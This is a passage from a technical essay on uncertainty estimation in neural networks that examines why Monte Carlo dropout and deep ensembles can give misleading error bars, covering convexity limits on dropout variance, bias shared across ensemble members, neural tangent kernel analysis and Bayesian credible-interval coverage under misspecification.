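*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) proves a related result for any network architecture. Dropout training minimises the average loss over the dataset plus a penalty. Copying every example 1,000 times leaves the average loss unchanged for every setting of the weights, so the same weights minimise the training objective and the distribution of dropout predictions does not change.

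Exact copies contain no new information, and Osband and colleagues call the lemma somewhat contrived. But the lemma also applies to new data with the same proportions as the old. Suppose one coin lands heads in 8 of 10 tosses and another in 8,000 of 10,000. With the uniform prior from the earlier coin example, the posterior standard deviation is 0.12 for the first coin and 0.004 for the second. A dropout model trained the same way on each dataset has the same spread for both.

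This can lead to poor decisions. Suppose a program repeatedly chooses between two slot machines, one of which pays out slightly more often. Each time, it runs one dropout pass per machine and plays the one with the higher predicted payout. Osband and colleagues show that the program keeps choosing the worse machine some of the time, however long it plays, so its losses grow in proportion to the number of plays. With a more reasonable approximation to the posterior, the losses grow only logarithmically.

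The lemma assumes a fixed dropout rate and a fixed penalty. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2020) points out that the variational argument requires weight decay to fall as the dataset grows. The formula for τ implies the same, because Nλ must stay constant if the noise level and prior do. In the single-number model, however, changing the penalty does not change the spread relative to the prediction. Osband and colleagues' version of that model includes weight decay, and its ratio of spread to mean is still √(p_d / (K(1 − p_d))), which depends only on the dropout rate p_d and the number of units K.

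### Choosing or learning the dropout rate

Developers often choose the dropout rate for reasons unrelated to uncertainty. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) uses a rate of 12.5% because, together with the chosen weight decay, it gave the highest accuracy. In *Conformal Prediction for Neural Operators* (2026), raising the rate from 0.01 to 0.20 increased the spread from 0.006 to 0.031 but reduced accuracy from 96.2% to 94.1%, and even the wider intervals contained fewer than half of the true values. The *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* lists Monte Carlo dropout as an option but warns that the results can be sensitive to the dropout rate and weight regularisation.

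*Concrete Dropout* (Gal, Hron and Kendall, 2017) learns the dropout rate during training instead. The variational objective includes the entropy of the masks, a measure of their randomness. Ordinary dropout training can ignore this term because it is constant when the rate is fixed. When the rate is learned, the term pushes it towards 0.5. The term's influence is inversely proportional to the number of training points, so with more data the misfit term dominates and pushes the rate down. Standard training methods cannot adjust the rate through masks that are exactly 0 or 1, so Concrete Dropout uses a continuous variable that is usually close to 0 or 1.

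In a test on a straight line with noise, the learned dropout rates were near 0.5 in every layer with 10 data points and between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000, and the spread fell too. Learning the rate avoids Osband's lemma, because copying the dataset changes N and therefore the learned rate. But the test doesn't show that the spread falls at the right speed. Between 10 and 10,000 points, a standard error falls by a factor of 32, while in Verdoja and Kyrki's formula, lowering the rate from 0.5 to 0.2 only halves the spread. The comparison is rough, since a deeper network can also reduce its spread by adjusting its weights. Osband and colleagues note that Concrete Dropout offers no guarantee about its speed of convergence or its error relative to exact Bayesian inference.

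Results on real data were mixed. Gal and colleagues compared Concrete Dropout with hand-tuned dropout on nine regression datasets, using a score that depends on both the predictions and their uncertainty. Concrete Dropout scored higher on four datasets and lower on five, though one of those differences was only 0.01. Before a final adjustment of the noise level, it had scored lower on eight. It improved calibration on a street-scene labelling task.

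The learned rates can also depend on when training stops. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) describes a car-crash model with 18 learned dropout rates. The developers kept the version from after 30 passes through the training data because it predicted best on validation data, but the rates were still changing then.

### Between two clusters of data

Suppose a company tests a drug at doses near 10 and 50 mg, and a network predicts its effect at 30 mg. Foong and colleagues prove that if the network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and dropout does not apply to the inputs, the spread at 30 mg cannot exceed the larger of the spreads at 10 and 50 mg. But we would expect the error bar to be wider at 30 mg, because there are no data there.

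A ReLU unit outputs ψ(a) = max(0, a), where a is the weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. Let a_i(x) be this sum for unit i. The network's output is

f(x) = Σ w_i ψ(a_i(x)) + b

Dropping a hidden unit has the same effect as setting its output weight w_i to zero. Dropout therefore makes the output weights random and independent, while every a_i(x) stays fixed. The variances of independent terms add up, so

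Var[f(x)] = Σ Var[w_i] ψ(a_i(x))² + Var[b]

The function ψ(a)² is zero for negative a and equals a² for positive a. It is *convex*, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Because a_i(x) changes linearly with x, ψ(a_i(x))² is also convex in x. Var[f(x)] is a sum of these functions with non-negative weights, so it is convex too. Between any two inputs, the variance therefore never exceeds the larger of its values at those inputs. The spread is the square root of the variance, so the same limit applies to it.

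The proof holds for any training data and training procedure, so neither more data nor a different dropout rate removes the limit. The spread can still grow outside the range of the data, as it did when Gal and Ghahramani extrapolated atmospheric CO₂ measurements with a deeper ReLU network. If dropout also applies to the inputs, the variance may not be convex. Even then, the variance at the origin, which is the average input for standardised data, cannot exceed the largest variance among any set of points that surround it.

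Convex variance alone does not show that dropout is wrong, because exact Bayesian linear regression has it too. Foong and colleagues therefore compared dropout with two references on data in two separate clusters. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate way to sample from a network's posterior, and a Gaussian process, a Bayesian model of functions that very wide networks approach. Both references gave much higher uncertainty between the clusters than near the data, while dropout gave about the same uncertainty in both places. The missing uncertainty is therefore due to the dropout approximation, not the underlying Bayesian model.

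### What deeper networks can represent and what training finds

The limit does not apply to networks with two or more hidden layers. Foong and colleagues prove that if dropout is not applied to the inputs, such networks can approximate any continuous mean function and any continuous, non-negative variance function at the same time, over any closed, bounded region.

The construction uses two units in the last hidden layer with the same output v(x) and output weights of +1 and −1. They contribute nothing when dropout keeps or removes both, and v(x) or −v(x) when it removes only one. Their average contribution is therefore zero, and its variance is 2p_d(1 − p_d)v(x)². The earlier layers can make v(x) approximate almost any function, so the pair can produce almost any variance. Many identical units with small output weights supply the mean, and the dropout noise in their sum averages out.

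In principle, a deeper network's spread could therefore be large wherever its errors are large, but training may not find weights that achieve this. Foong and colleagues first trained a two-layer dropout network to match the mean and variance of a Gaussian process, including the extra uncertainty between clusters of data. They then gradually switched to the standard dropout objective and trained for another 100,000 iterations, after which the extra uncertainty was gone. Poor starting weights cannot explain this, so the objective is at least partly responsible. In networks with up to ten hidden layers, the spread between the clusters was often about a tenth of the Gaussian process's. With a narrower prior, the shortfall was smaller, but the spread near the data was more often too large.

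In one experiment from the same study, the spread was a poor guide even for ranking. A program chose which examples to label in a dataset on ship engines with 14 input variables. Starting from five labelled examples, it added the one with the largest predicted variance, retrained the model, and repeated this 50 times. For dropout with one hidden layer, the final test error was 0.69, compared with 0.22 when the program chose examples at random. For the Gaussian process, choosing by variance reduced the error from 0.12 to 0.04. The dropout spread stayed high in clusters that the program had already sampled heavily, so the program kept choosing examples from them. With three hidden layers, choosing by spread was slightly better than choosing at random, with an error of 0.38 compared with 0.43.

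### A test with a gap in the data

Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2026), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, looked for the same problem in a small regression task. The true function was a sine wave plus a random quadratic curve, with inputs between −1.3 and 1.3. The training sets had 15, 50 or 150 points, with none between −0.5 and 0.5. The dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 units and a dropout rate of 0.15, so Foong and colleagues' one-layer theorem did not restrict its spread. The comparison models were a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network whose weights were sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

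The intervals of both Bayesian models widened in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, but the dropout intervals had nearly the same width everywhere. Adding noise to the training data made the dropout intervals wider, unlike in the single-number model, but they were still no wider in the gap. Repeating the experiment with four different random starts changed the predicted curve but not this pattern.

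A two-dimensional version compared the spread with the actual errors. The training points all lay outside a circular hole, and the true function oscillated inside it. The dropout network, trained on 10,000 points, had large errors in the hole, but its spread there was no larger than elsewhere. The Gaussian process, trained on 500 points, fit the training data about as well, and its uncertainty was higher in the hole.

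These are small artificial problems, and the one-dimensional comparison does not fully isolate the effect of dropout, because the Bayesian network used a different type of unit. Djupskås and colleagues call for more experiments before anyone rejects the method outright. Their result agrees with Foong and colleagues' tests, which used matching architectures and priors. Djupskås and colleagues also found that combining the predictions of dropout networks trained from different random starts partly fixed the problem. The intervals widened in the gap because the networks' predictions differed most where there was no data.

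## Deep ensembles: what disagreement between networks measures

Separately trained networks can disagree where the passes of a single dropout network agree, as happened in the gap in Djupskås and colleagues' data. A deep ensemble's spread comes entirely from disagreement between its networks. It measures how much the random choices in training affect a prediction, but not errors that all the networks share.

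### The algorithm

In the full method of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, network m has two outputs for an input x: a prediction μ_m(x) and an estimate σ_m²(x) of the variance of the noise. The procedure is:

1. Draw random starting weights for each of M networks. The default is M = 5.
2. Train each network on the whole dataset, in its own random order, to minimise the average of log σ_m²(x)/2 + (y − μ_m(x))²/(2σ_m²(x)).
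3. Average the M predictions to get the ensemble's prediction μ(x).
4. Compute the total variance, (1/M) Σ σ_m²(x) + (1/M) Σ (μ_m(x) − μ(x))².

For a given error, the loss in step 2 is smallest when σ_m² equals the squared error, so the network learns to output a large variance where its errors are large. Optionally, the network also trains on a copy of each input shifted slightly in the direction that increases the loss.

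The first term in step 4 is the average noise estimate and the second is the squared spread. Gillis and Trappenberg call them the aleatoric and epistemic components. To get intervals, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues treat the result as a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and this total variance.

Many older ensemble methods train each member on a different *bootstrap sample*, made by drawing as many examples as the dataset contains, with replacement. Such a sample includes only about 63% of the dataset's distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bootstrapping made performance worse, so they train all their networks on the same data.

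### Three sources of error

Suppose many hospitals each collect a dataset D from the same source, and each trains many networks. The networks at one hospital differ only in their *seed* s, a number that determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Let f_{D,s}(x) be the resulting prediction of a tumour's volume. By the law of total variance,

Var[f_{D,s}(x)] = E_D[Var_s(f_{D,s}(x))] + Var_D(E_s[f_{D,s}(x)])

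The first term is *training randomness*, the variance between networks at the same hospital, averaged over hospitals. The second is *data variability*, the variance between the hospitals' average predictions. Huang, Lam and Zhang (2023) use a similar split in their work on confidence intervals for very wide networks.

Neither term involves the true volume f(x). The difference between f(x) and the average prediction over all hospitals and seeds is the *bias*. For a single network, the expected squared error is

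bias² + data variability + training randomness

Each hospital has one dataset, so the squared spread of its ensemble can estimate only the training randomness. Estimating data variability would require other datasets or a way to imitate them, and estimating bias would require the true volumes.

Averaging M networks divides the contribution of training randomness to the expected squared error by M. Suppose the bias is 1.5 cm³, the standard deviation between hospitals is 0.4 and the spread within each hospital is 0.5. The expected squared error is then 2.25 + 0.16 + 0.25 = 2.66 for one network and 2.25 + 0.16 + 0.05 = 2.46 for an ensemble of five. The spread within a hospital therefore measures the part of the error that averaging mostly removes.

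### A bias that more networks cannot reveal

For example, a hospital's networks might predict 12.0 cm³ on average over all possible seeds, with a spread of 0.5 cm³, when the true volume is 13.5 cm³. The networks share an error of 1.5 cm³, three times the spread. As the hospital adds networks, the interval "mean ± 2 spreads" settles at 11 to 13 cm³, which excludes the true volume.

Small ensembles do slightly better, but only because their predictions sometimes happen to be unusually far apart. If the predictions are normally distributed, the interval from five networks contains 13.5 about 9% of the time. The rate falls below 1% with 20 networks and is practically zero with 100.

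Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, show how such a bias can arise even when the networks could represent the true function. Their artificial dataset follows a curve that oscillates rapidly with almost no noise on the left and varies slowly with a lot of noise on the right. Weight decay, early stopping and similar techniques favour smooth functions, so all the networks in an ensemble smoothed over the oscillations in the same way. The spread of their predictions on the left was therefore small, even though the errors there were large.

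The estimated noise on the left was much too large. Jiménez and colleagues explain that the expected noise estimate is the true noise variance plus the squared error of the mean prediction. The network cannot separate its systematic error from randomness in the outcomes.

This mistake can make the full interval more accurate. In the tumour example, the estimated noise variance would be 2.29 instead of the true 0.04, which is enough to widen the interval past 13.5. But a network can learn this larger variance only from errors it makes on the training data. If it fits the training scans closely and is wrong only on a new kind of scan, the noise estimate and the spread may both be small.

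### How much variation comes from the seed

*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) measured how large the data variability that ensembles may miss is for classifiers, using *mutual information* in place of variance. Mutual information is the entropy of the averaged class probabilities minus the average entropy of the individual networks' probabilities. If there are two classes, and one network gives the first class a probability of 0.9 while another gives it 0.1, the average is 0.5, with an entropy of 1 bit. Each network's own entropy is 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. If both networks give 0.5, the mutual information is zero.

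A Bayesian analysis averages over the posterior. Jain and Bates replace the posterior with a bootstrap. They give each training example a random weight, find the parameters that best fit the reweighted data, then repeat with new weights. The variation between the fits imitates the variation that new datasets would produce.

Jain and Bates prove that the ratio between the Bayesian mutual information and the bootstrap estimate tends to one as the dataset grows. The theorem assumes that the model is correctly specified, meaning that some setting of the parameters exactly matches the process that produced the data. It also assumes that the parameters are identifiable, meaning that different settings give different predictions. They acknowledge that both assumptions can seem tenuous for deep networks. Identifiability fails for ordinary networks because swapping two hidden units together with their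 weights leaves the predictions unchanged.

The theorem supports the bootstrap estimate under its assumptions, but it doesn't show that variation between seeds is a good substitute. It concerns the parameters that best fit the reweighted data. If these are unique and training always finds them, the seed makes no difference and every network in a deep ensemble is identical. All the uncertainty in the theorem's setting comes from the data, and a deep ensemble would measure none of it.

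The experiments do not depend on the theorem. For each of three datasets, Jain and Bates made ten reweighted versions of the training data and trained ten networks on each version, using different seeds. They split the bootstrap estimate into a part due to seeds and a part due to resampling the data, and compared both with an ordinary ensemble of ten networks. For ImageNet, a much larger dataset, they used four versions and four seeds. The ratios in the table are slopes of lines fitted across test inputs.

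| Dataset | Task | Resampling part relative to seed part | Ensemble estimate relative to seed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 images, 10 classes | 0.21 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet | 1.28 million images, 1,000 classes | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| ISIC 2016 | 900 images of skin lesions, benign or malignant | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| AG News | 120,000 news articles, 4 topics | 0.42 | 0.88 |

The ensemble reproduced most of the seed part and ranked the inputs similarly, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.96. Based on these slopes, it captured roughly 54% to 78% of the whole bootstrap estimate. Jain and Bates conclude that deep ensembles work well because they capture the larger part of the uncertainty. They also suggest that training a bigger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than collecting more data.

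The resampling part may be even smaller than the table suggests, because an average over a few seeds still contains some training randomness, which looks like a difference between datasets. If the seeds were independent, this effect would produce a ratio of about 0.10 with ten seeds and 0.25 with four, even with no data variability.

If data variability were all that ensembles missed, their intervals would be only moderately too narrow. Mutual information is roughly proportional to the variance of the predictions when they are close together, so capturing 54% to 78% of it corresponds to a spread about 12% to 27% too small. But a bias shared by all the networks can make the intervals too narrow by any amount.

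### Comparing an ensemble with many retrained networks

Jiménez and colleagues compare ensembles with what they call a *reference distribution*, the distribution of predictions when both the dataset and the seed vary. For their artificial curve, they could generate new datasets at will, and they trained ten networks on each of 20 datasets.

They also used records of 1.2 million New York taxi trips to predict the logarithm of a trip's duration. Because they could not draw new datasets, they divided the records into 100 separate sets of about 12,000 trips and trained five networks on each, for a total of 500. The networks' predictions had an average variance of 0.0129, of which 0.0096 came from training randomness. An ordinary ensemble trained on 1% of the records had a squared spread of 0.0083, about 86% of the variance from training randomness and 64% of the total variance.

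These figures agree closely with those of Jain and Bates. Data variability was 0.34 times the training randomness, within their range of 0.21 to 0.55, and 86% is within their range of 83% to 94%. The two studies agree even though one used classifiers and reweighted data and the other used regression and separate datasets.

The gap was larger on the artificial curve. With 100 training points, the ensemble's average squared spread was 0.007, while the variance of the reference distribution was 0.041. Data variability cannot explain all of this difference, because training randomness was the larger part of the reference variance at almost every input. The networks in the reference distribution also always made 500 passes through the data, while those in the ensembles made between 50 and 500, which may have made the ensemble networks' predictions more alike.

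Bias was also large on the artificial curve. With 100 training points, the ensemble's average bias was 0.147, compared with a typical spread of about 0.08. With 500 points, the bias fell to 0.100 and the spread to about 0.06, so the bias was still larger.

Bootstrapping did not solve the problem. When Jiménez and colleagues trained each network on a random 60% of the data, the squared spread was 0.006 on the curve and 0.0082 on the taxi data, slightly less than for ordinary ensembles. They note that bootstrapping only reuses examples already in the dataset and that its guarantees are only approximate for finite samples.

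Both papers find that a deep ensemble mainly measures training randomness, and that this randomness is usually larger than data variability. Jain and Bates compare the ensemble with the Bayesian uncertainty of a correctly specified model, which assumes no bias from misspecification. Jiménez and colleagues instead want to know how far a prediction may be from the truth, which is what matters for an error bar. For that purpose, an estimate that leaves out bias is incomplete.

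Jiménez and colleagues advise developers of safety-critical systems to check for bias with held-out data or expert knowledge, and to treat estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds. Treating them as lower bounds is sound for a typical single network, because its expected squared error includes training randomness as well as bias and data variability. It is not sound for the ensemble's averaged prediction, since averaging can reduce the error below the spread between networks.

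### What averaging guarantees

If the loss is convex, the loss of an ensemble's averaged prediction is at most the average loss of its members. This follows from Jensen's inequality and holds for every input and every possible outcome, with no assumptions about the data. McAfee and Barnes (2025), in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, call it perhaps the most important property of deep ensembles.

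For squared error, the size of the improvement is exactly the squared spread:

average squared error of the members = squared error of the average + squared spread

If the true volume is 13.5 cm³, the five earlier predictions of 11.2, 11.9, 12.0, 12.3 and 12.6 cm³ have an average squared error of 2.47. Their mean, 12.0, has a squared error of 2.25, and their variance is 0.22. The equation holds for any true volume, so averaging these five predictions always lowers the squared error by 0.22 compared with the members' average. The variance does not limit the squared error of the mean prediction, which is 2.25 here. The mean prediction can also be worse than the best member, which in this case predicts 12.6 and has a squared error of 0.81.

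The same equation holds for the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted class probabilities. McAfee and Barnes used an ensemble of 100 networks to predict El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, in climate simulations. Accuracy and the quality of the probabilities stopped improving after about 10 to 20 networks. When the simulated climate warmed and the inputs began to differ from the training data, disagreement increased along with the errors, so it was a useful warning of this particular change.

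Averaging can also make intervals too wide. Yang and Yee (2023) predicted six aerodynamic coefficients of a missile from its flight conditions in *Towards Reliable Uncertainty Quantification via Deep Ensemble in Multi-output Regression Task*. They trained on about 7,800 simulation results, then calculated the factor by which to multiply the ensemble's standard deviations to fit held-out data. The best factor was 0.77 on average with two networks and 0.135 with 16, so the larger ensemble's intervals were about seven times too wide.

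Their explanation follows from the equation for squared error. The ensemble's squared error is lower than its members' average by the squared spread, and its predicted variance is higher than their average by the same amount. The ensemble's intervals are therefore too wide if the individual networks have well-calibrated noise estimates, but these two changes can improve calibration if the networks are overconfident.

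This explains the direction of Yang and Yee's result, but probably not its full size. If the networks are independent, going from two to 16 less than doubles the expected variance between them. The prediction error in the study hardly changed. Whatever the remaining cause, the study shows that an ensemble's interval isn't a reliable lower bound on the error either. Its width depends on the number of networks, the quality of their noise estimates, and how much is unknown.

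### Five networks are a small sample

Suppose, as generously as possible, that the true value behaves exactly like the prediction of one more network. In technical terms, the truth and the M predictions are exchangeable. Each of these M + 1 numbers is then equally likely to be the smallest, and equally likely to be the largest. The true value lies outside the range of the predictions only if it is the smallest or the largest, which has probability 2/(M + 1). The range therefore contains the truth with probability

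1 − 2/(M + 1) = (M − 1)/(M + 1)

For five networks, this is 4/6, or 67%. A probability of 95% requires 39 networks, and 99% requires 199. The range of five predictions therefore can't support a statement about rare errors, even under ideal conditions.

Assuming a normal distribution gives somewhat better coverage, because the interval can extend beyond the most extreme predictions. But five predictions give imprecise estimates of the mean and standard deviation. If the truth were a sixth draw from the same normal distribution, it would fall within two sample standard deviations of the sample mean about 86% of the time. Reaching 95% would take about three standard deviations.

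In practice, the true volume of a tumour is not exchangeable with the networks' predictions, because the predictions all come from the same training procedure, with the same data, architecture and loss, and the true volume does not. If a rare kind of tumour is missing from the training data, all the networks may underestimate its size, and the true volume is then the largest of the M + 1 numbers almost every time.

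In the earlier example, with a shared bias of three spreads, the range of 39 normally distributed predictions would contain the truth about 5% of the time instead of 95%. With 199 networks, the range would contain the truth about 24% of the time, and only because one prediction happened to be very far from the others.

A hospital with labelled test scans can check this assumption. With five networks, the true volume should be below all the predictions in about a sixth of the scans and above all of them in another sixth. If it falls outside the range of predictions in much more than a third of the scans, the networks share errors. Passing the check is evidence only about scans like those tested.

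Exchangeability would hold in one theoretical case, where nature drew the true function at random from a known prior and the networks' predictions were independent draws from the exact posterior given the data. The truth would then be another draw from that posterior. The next question is whether a deep ensemble samples from a posterior.

### Very wide networks

Infinitely wide networks are simple enough to answer the question exactly. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, build on earlier results showing that such networks, with suitable scaling, behave during training as if they were linear in their weights. Let X and Y be the training inputs and labels, and let f₀ be the random function that a network computes before training. After training on squared error, the network computes

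f(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (Y − f₀(X))

The function Θ is the *neural tangent kernel*, which describes how much a training step on one input changes the prediction at another. The bracket contains the untrained network's errors on the training data, and the factors in front of it convert those errors into a correction to the prediction at x.

Since f₀ averages to zero over seeds, the average prediction is Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ Y. The random part that remains is

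f₀(x) − Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ f₀(X)

In this limit, the spread depends on the architecture, the starting weights and the training inputs, but not on the labels Y, which do not appear in this expression. Two datasets with the same inputs therefore give ensembles with the same spread, even if the labels follow a straight line in one and oscillate wildly in the other.

The spread also depends on whether we subtract each network's initial output before training, a choice unrelated to the data. If we do, every network starts at zero for all inputs, so they all learn the same function. The average prediction stays the same, but the spread becomes zero.

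The variance of a Gaussian process posterior does not depend on the labels either, provided its hyperparameters are fixed. But the ensemble's variance involves two different kernels, K for the covariance of the starting function f₀ and Θ for the corrections. A Gaussian process posterior uses the same kernel for both, so the trained ensemble is not a sample from such a posterior.

He and colleagues correct this by adding to each network a fixed random function with covariance Θ − K. The starting function then has covariance Θ, and an infinitely wide trained network is an exact draw from the Gaussian process posterior with kernel Θ. They also prove that an ordinary ensemble's variance is never larger than that of this posterior. On a small problem with two clusters of data, the ordinary ensemble was overconfident away from the data, while the modified one closely matched the posterior.

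When predicting flight delays in 2008, the modified ensemble did slightly worse than the ordinary one on flights soon after those in the training data, but it deteriorated less on later flights. He et al. say that we can't know in general when the wider intervals will help, because models in practice are always misspecified.

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) interpret the spread differently in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, using a simpler model. Its hidden units are set at random, and training adjusts only the output weights. It has more hidden units than training examples, so it can fit the training data exactly.

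Under mild conditions, averaging infinitely many such models provably gives the same predictions as a single infinitely wide model. The variance between the models is therefore the expected squared difference between one finite model and the infinitely wide one. It measures how much the prediction would change if the model were larger, which is not generally the same as how far the prediction is from the truth.

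Many earlier analyses assumed that the random hidden units follow a Gaussian distribution. The variance is then proportional to that of a Gaussian process, which seems to support a Bayesian reading. Dern and colleagues show that this reading generally fails without the Gaussian assumption. For example, if the inputs have only a few variables, a hidden unit's values on the training data may determine its value at a new input, whereas with Gaussian units that value would still be partly random.

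Their experiments with fully trained networks on California house prices showed a similar but less sharp pattern. Once the networks were large enough, an ensemble's predictions were close to those of a single larger network. These theories cover simplified training, so they do not establish what every practical ensemble measures. But they show that an arbitrarily large ensemble can still fail to sample from a posterior.

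### Large pretrained models

A large network may itself average over many internal variations, which can make separately trained copies agree. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) proposes this as a reason why disagreement vanishes in large models. It proves that if each member of an ensemble is itself an ensemble, the disagreement between members tends to zero as those inner ensembles grow. Random forests, which average many decision trees, show the effect clearly.

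In the tumour example, if each member averages 25 independent networks with a spread of 0.5 cm³, the spread between members is only 0.1 cm³. The interval of two spreads on either side shrinks to about 11.8 to 12.2 cm³, but the shared error is still 1.5 cm³, now 15 times the spread.

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how quickly this happens in language models, which assign probabilities to the next piece of text. They split a model's avoidable loss into two parts. The *visible* part is how much combining the members' predictions reduces the loss, and it is zero if the members agree. The *invisible* part is the avoidable loss that remains after combining.

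For the measure they mainly use, computing the visible part requires only the members' predictions. The invisible part depends on the best achievable loss, which nobody knows exactly, so they had to estimate it.

The invisible part can be large. In an extreme case, a model that ignores the preceding text and always gives each word a probability equal to its overall frequency can be perfectly calibrated. Five copies of it would agree completely, so the visible part would be zero, even though they use none of the information in the preceding text about the next word.

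Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared pairs and groups of public models on text from August 2026. Within each model family, disagreement was roughly proportional to N^(−γ), where N is the number of parameters and γ ranged from 0.12 to 0.20. A tenfold increase in parameters reduced it by about 24% to 37%. In smaller character-level models that the researchers trained, γ was about 0.08, and adding training data beyond a moderate amount changed the disagreement little.

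The invisible part fell faster, by about 42% to 53% for each tenfold increase in the size of the public models. Disagreement therefore made up a growing share of the avoidable loss, although it shrank in absolute terms. This is better for ensembles than a complete collapse, but the result concerns average loss over many texts. The remaining invisible loss can still be concentrated in questions that all the models answer wrongly.

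The results also depend on how much training the members share. Training several large models from scratch is expensive, so developers often train one model and then continue training several copies of it. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that disagreement between the copies falls predictably the later they separate.

The same limitation applies to ensembles made with LoRA, which adapts a pretrained model by training a small set of additional weights. The members share the same pretrained model and differ only in these added weights. If the pretraining data contained a mistaken claim about a drug, every member may repeat it, and their agreement would only reflect their shared pretraining.

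## Would exact Bayesian inference supply the guarantee?

Exact Bayesian inference would not supply the guarantee, so poor approximation of the posterior is not the only reason Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles lack it. Under the exact posterior, a 95% credible interval contains the unknown with probability 95% by definition, but this probability is an average over all the truths that the prior allows. Coverage can be much lower for the actual truth. Alaa and van der Schaar note that even exact inference does not guarantee coverage over repeated datasets from a fixed truth.

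### An interval that is right on average

Suppose a factory makes laboratory scales, and each scale has a fixed offset θ, in milligrams, that it adds to every reading. Across scales, the offsets follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, which is the prior. A technician weighs a reference weight once and subtracts its known value from the reading to get y = θ + e, where the noise e is normal with variance 1.

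The prior and the reading are equally precise, so the posterior mean is halfway between 0 and y. The posterior variance is 1/2, and the 95% credible interval is y/2 ± 1.39.

For one particular scale, the offset θ is fixed and only the noise e varies. The interval contains θ if e is within 2.77 of θ. This happens 99% of the time if θ is 0, but only 41% of the time if θ is 3, because e must then be between 0.23 and 5.77. Moving the estimate halfway to zero helps when the offset is small and hurts when it is large.

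Averaged over all scales, coverage is exactly 95%, but it is lower for the scales with offsets more than 1.13 mg from zero, which are about a quarter of the total. The usual 95% confidence interval, y ± 1.96, has 95% coverage for every offset, but it is about 40% longer.

Haußmann and colleagues distinguish coverage averaged over the prior from coverage at each true value. A simulation that draws its true values from the prior checks only the average.

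### What the Bayesian gets in return

If the prior is right, the credible interval's 95% probability holds for the particular reading observed. Suppose the reading is y = 3. The credible interval runs from 0.11 to 2.89, and 95% of all scales that give this reading have an offset in that range. The confidence interval runs from 1.04 to 4.96 and contains the offset of only 74% of these scales. It contains the offset for 95% of readings overall, but a reading as high as 3 is usually due partly to noise, and the confidence interval does not account for this.

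The same is true of a neural network. If the true function were a random draw from the prior and the noise model were correct, the exact posterior would give a valid probability for this dataset at every input. The impossibility theorems do not rule this out, because the prior can give very little probability to functions that match every training scan and then jump at a new one. *CLT in high-dimensional Bayesian linear regression with low SNR* (2025) simulated linear regression with many coefficients and found that 95% credible intervals kept their 95% coverage when the prior matched the distribution of the true coefficients.

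The factory can check its prior by measuring many scales carefully. There is only one true relation between brain scans and tumour volumes, so nobody can check a prior over such relations in the same way. Developers usually give each weight an independent normal prior, which makes it hard to tell which functions are likely under that prior. Sheinkman and Wade (2025), in *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, call understanding the link between the prior on weights and the resulting functions a major challenge.

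### When the data outweigh the prior

More readings from the same scale reduce the prior's influence. The table shows the coverage of the 95% credible interval in the scale example.

| True offset | 1 reading | 10 readings | 100 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 96% | 95% |
| 1 | 96% | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 78% | 92% | 95% |
| 3 | 41% | 86% | 94% |

The *Bernstein–von Mises theorem* describes this convergence in general. Let θ₀ be the true parameter and θ̂ the maximum likelihood estimate, the value that makes the observed data most probable. The *Fisher information* I measures how much one observation reveals about the parameter. When the number of observations n is large, the posterior is approximately normal with mean θ̂ and variance 1/(nI). Over repeated datasets, θ̂ is approximately normal with mean θ₀ and the same variance. An interval that holds 95% of the posterior therefore contains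 θ₀ in about 95% of datasets.

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, list the conditions for the classical theorem:

- The model is correctly specified.
- The parameter is identifiable, so no two values are equivalent.
- The probability of the data changes smoothly with the parameter, and the Fisher information is not zero in any direction.
- The prior has positive density around the true value. If it excluded offsets above 2, no amount of data would produce an interval containing 3.
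- The number of parameters is finite and stays fixed as the data grow.

Even when all these conditions hold, the theorem is only a large-sample limit.

### When the model is wrong

Kleijn and van der Vaart also studied what happens without the first condition. The posterior still concentrates around the parameter value whose distribution is closest to the truth in KL divergence. But the posterior's width reflects the noise the model assumes, while the estimate varies with the actual noise.

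In their example, the model assumes normal data with variance 1, but the actual variance is σ². With n observations, the 95% credible interval extends about 1.96/√n either side of the average, but it would need to extend 1.96σ/√n for 95% coverage. If σ is 2, the interval is half as long as it should be and contains the true mean 67% of the time. With a flat prior, this coverage is the same for ten observations and ten million, because the interval and the error shrink at the same rate. If σ is 10, coverage is 16%. If σ is 0.5, coverage is above 99.9% and the interval is longer than necessary. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) shows that credible sets in models with several levels can also be too small or too large, depending on the true distribution.

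The posterior in this example settles on the true mean, but when the model can't represent the true function, more data can make coverage worse. Suppose the true function is f(x) = x², the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model allows only straight lines. The best-fitting line, x − 1/6, is off by 0.17 at x = 0 however much data there is. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the credible interval at x = 0 extends about 0.04 either side of the line with 100 points and 0.004 with 10,000, so its coverage is almost zero in both cases.

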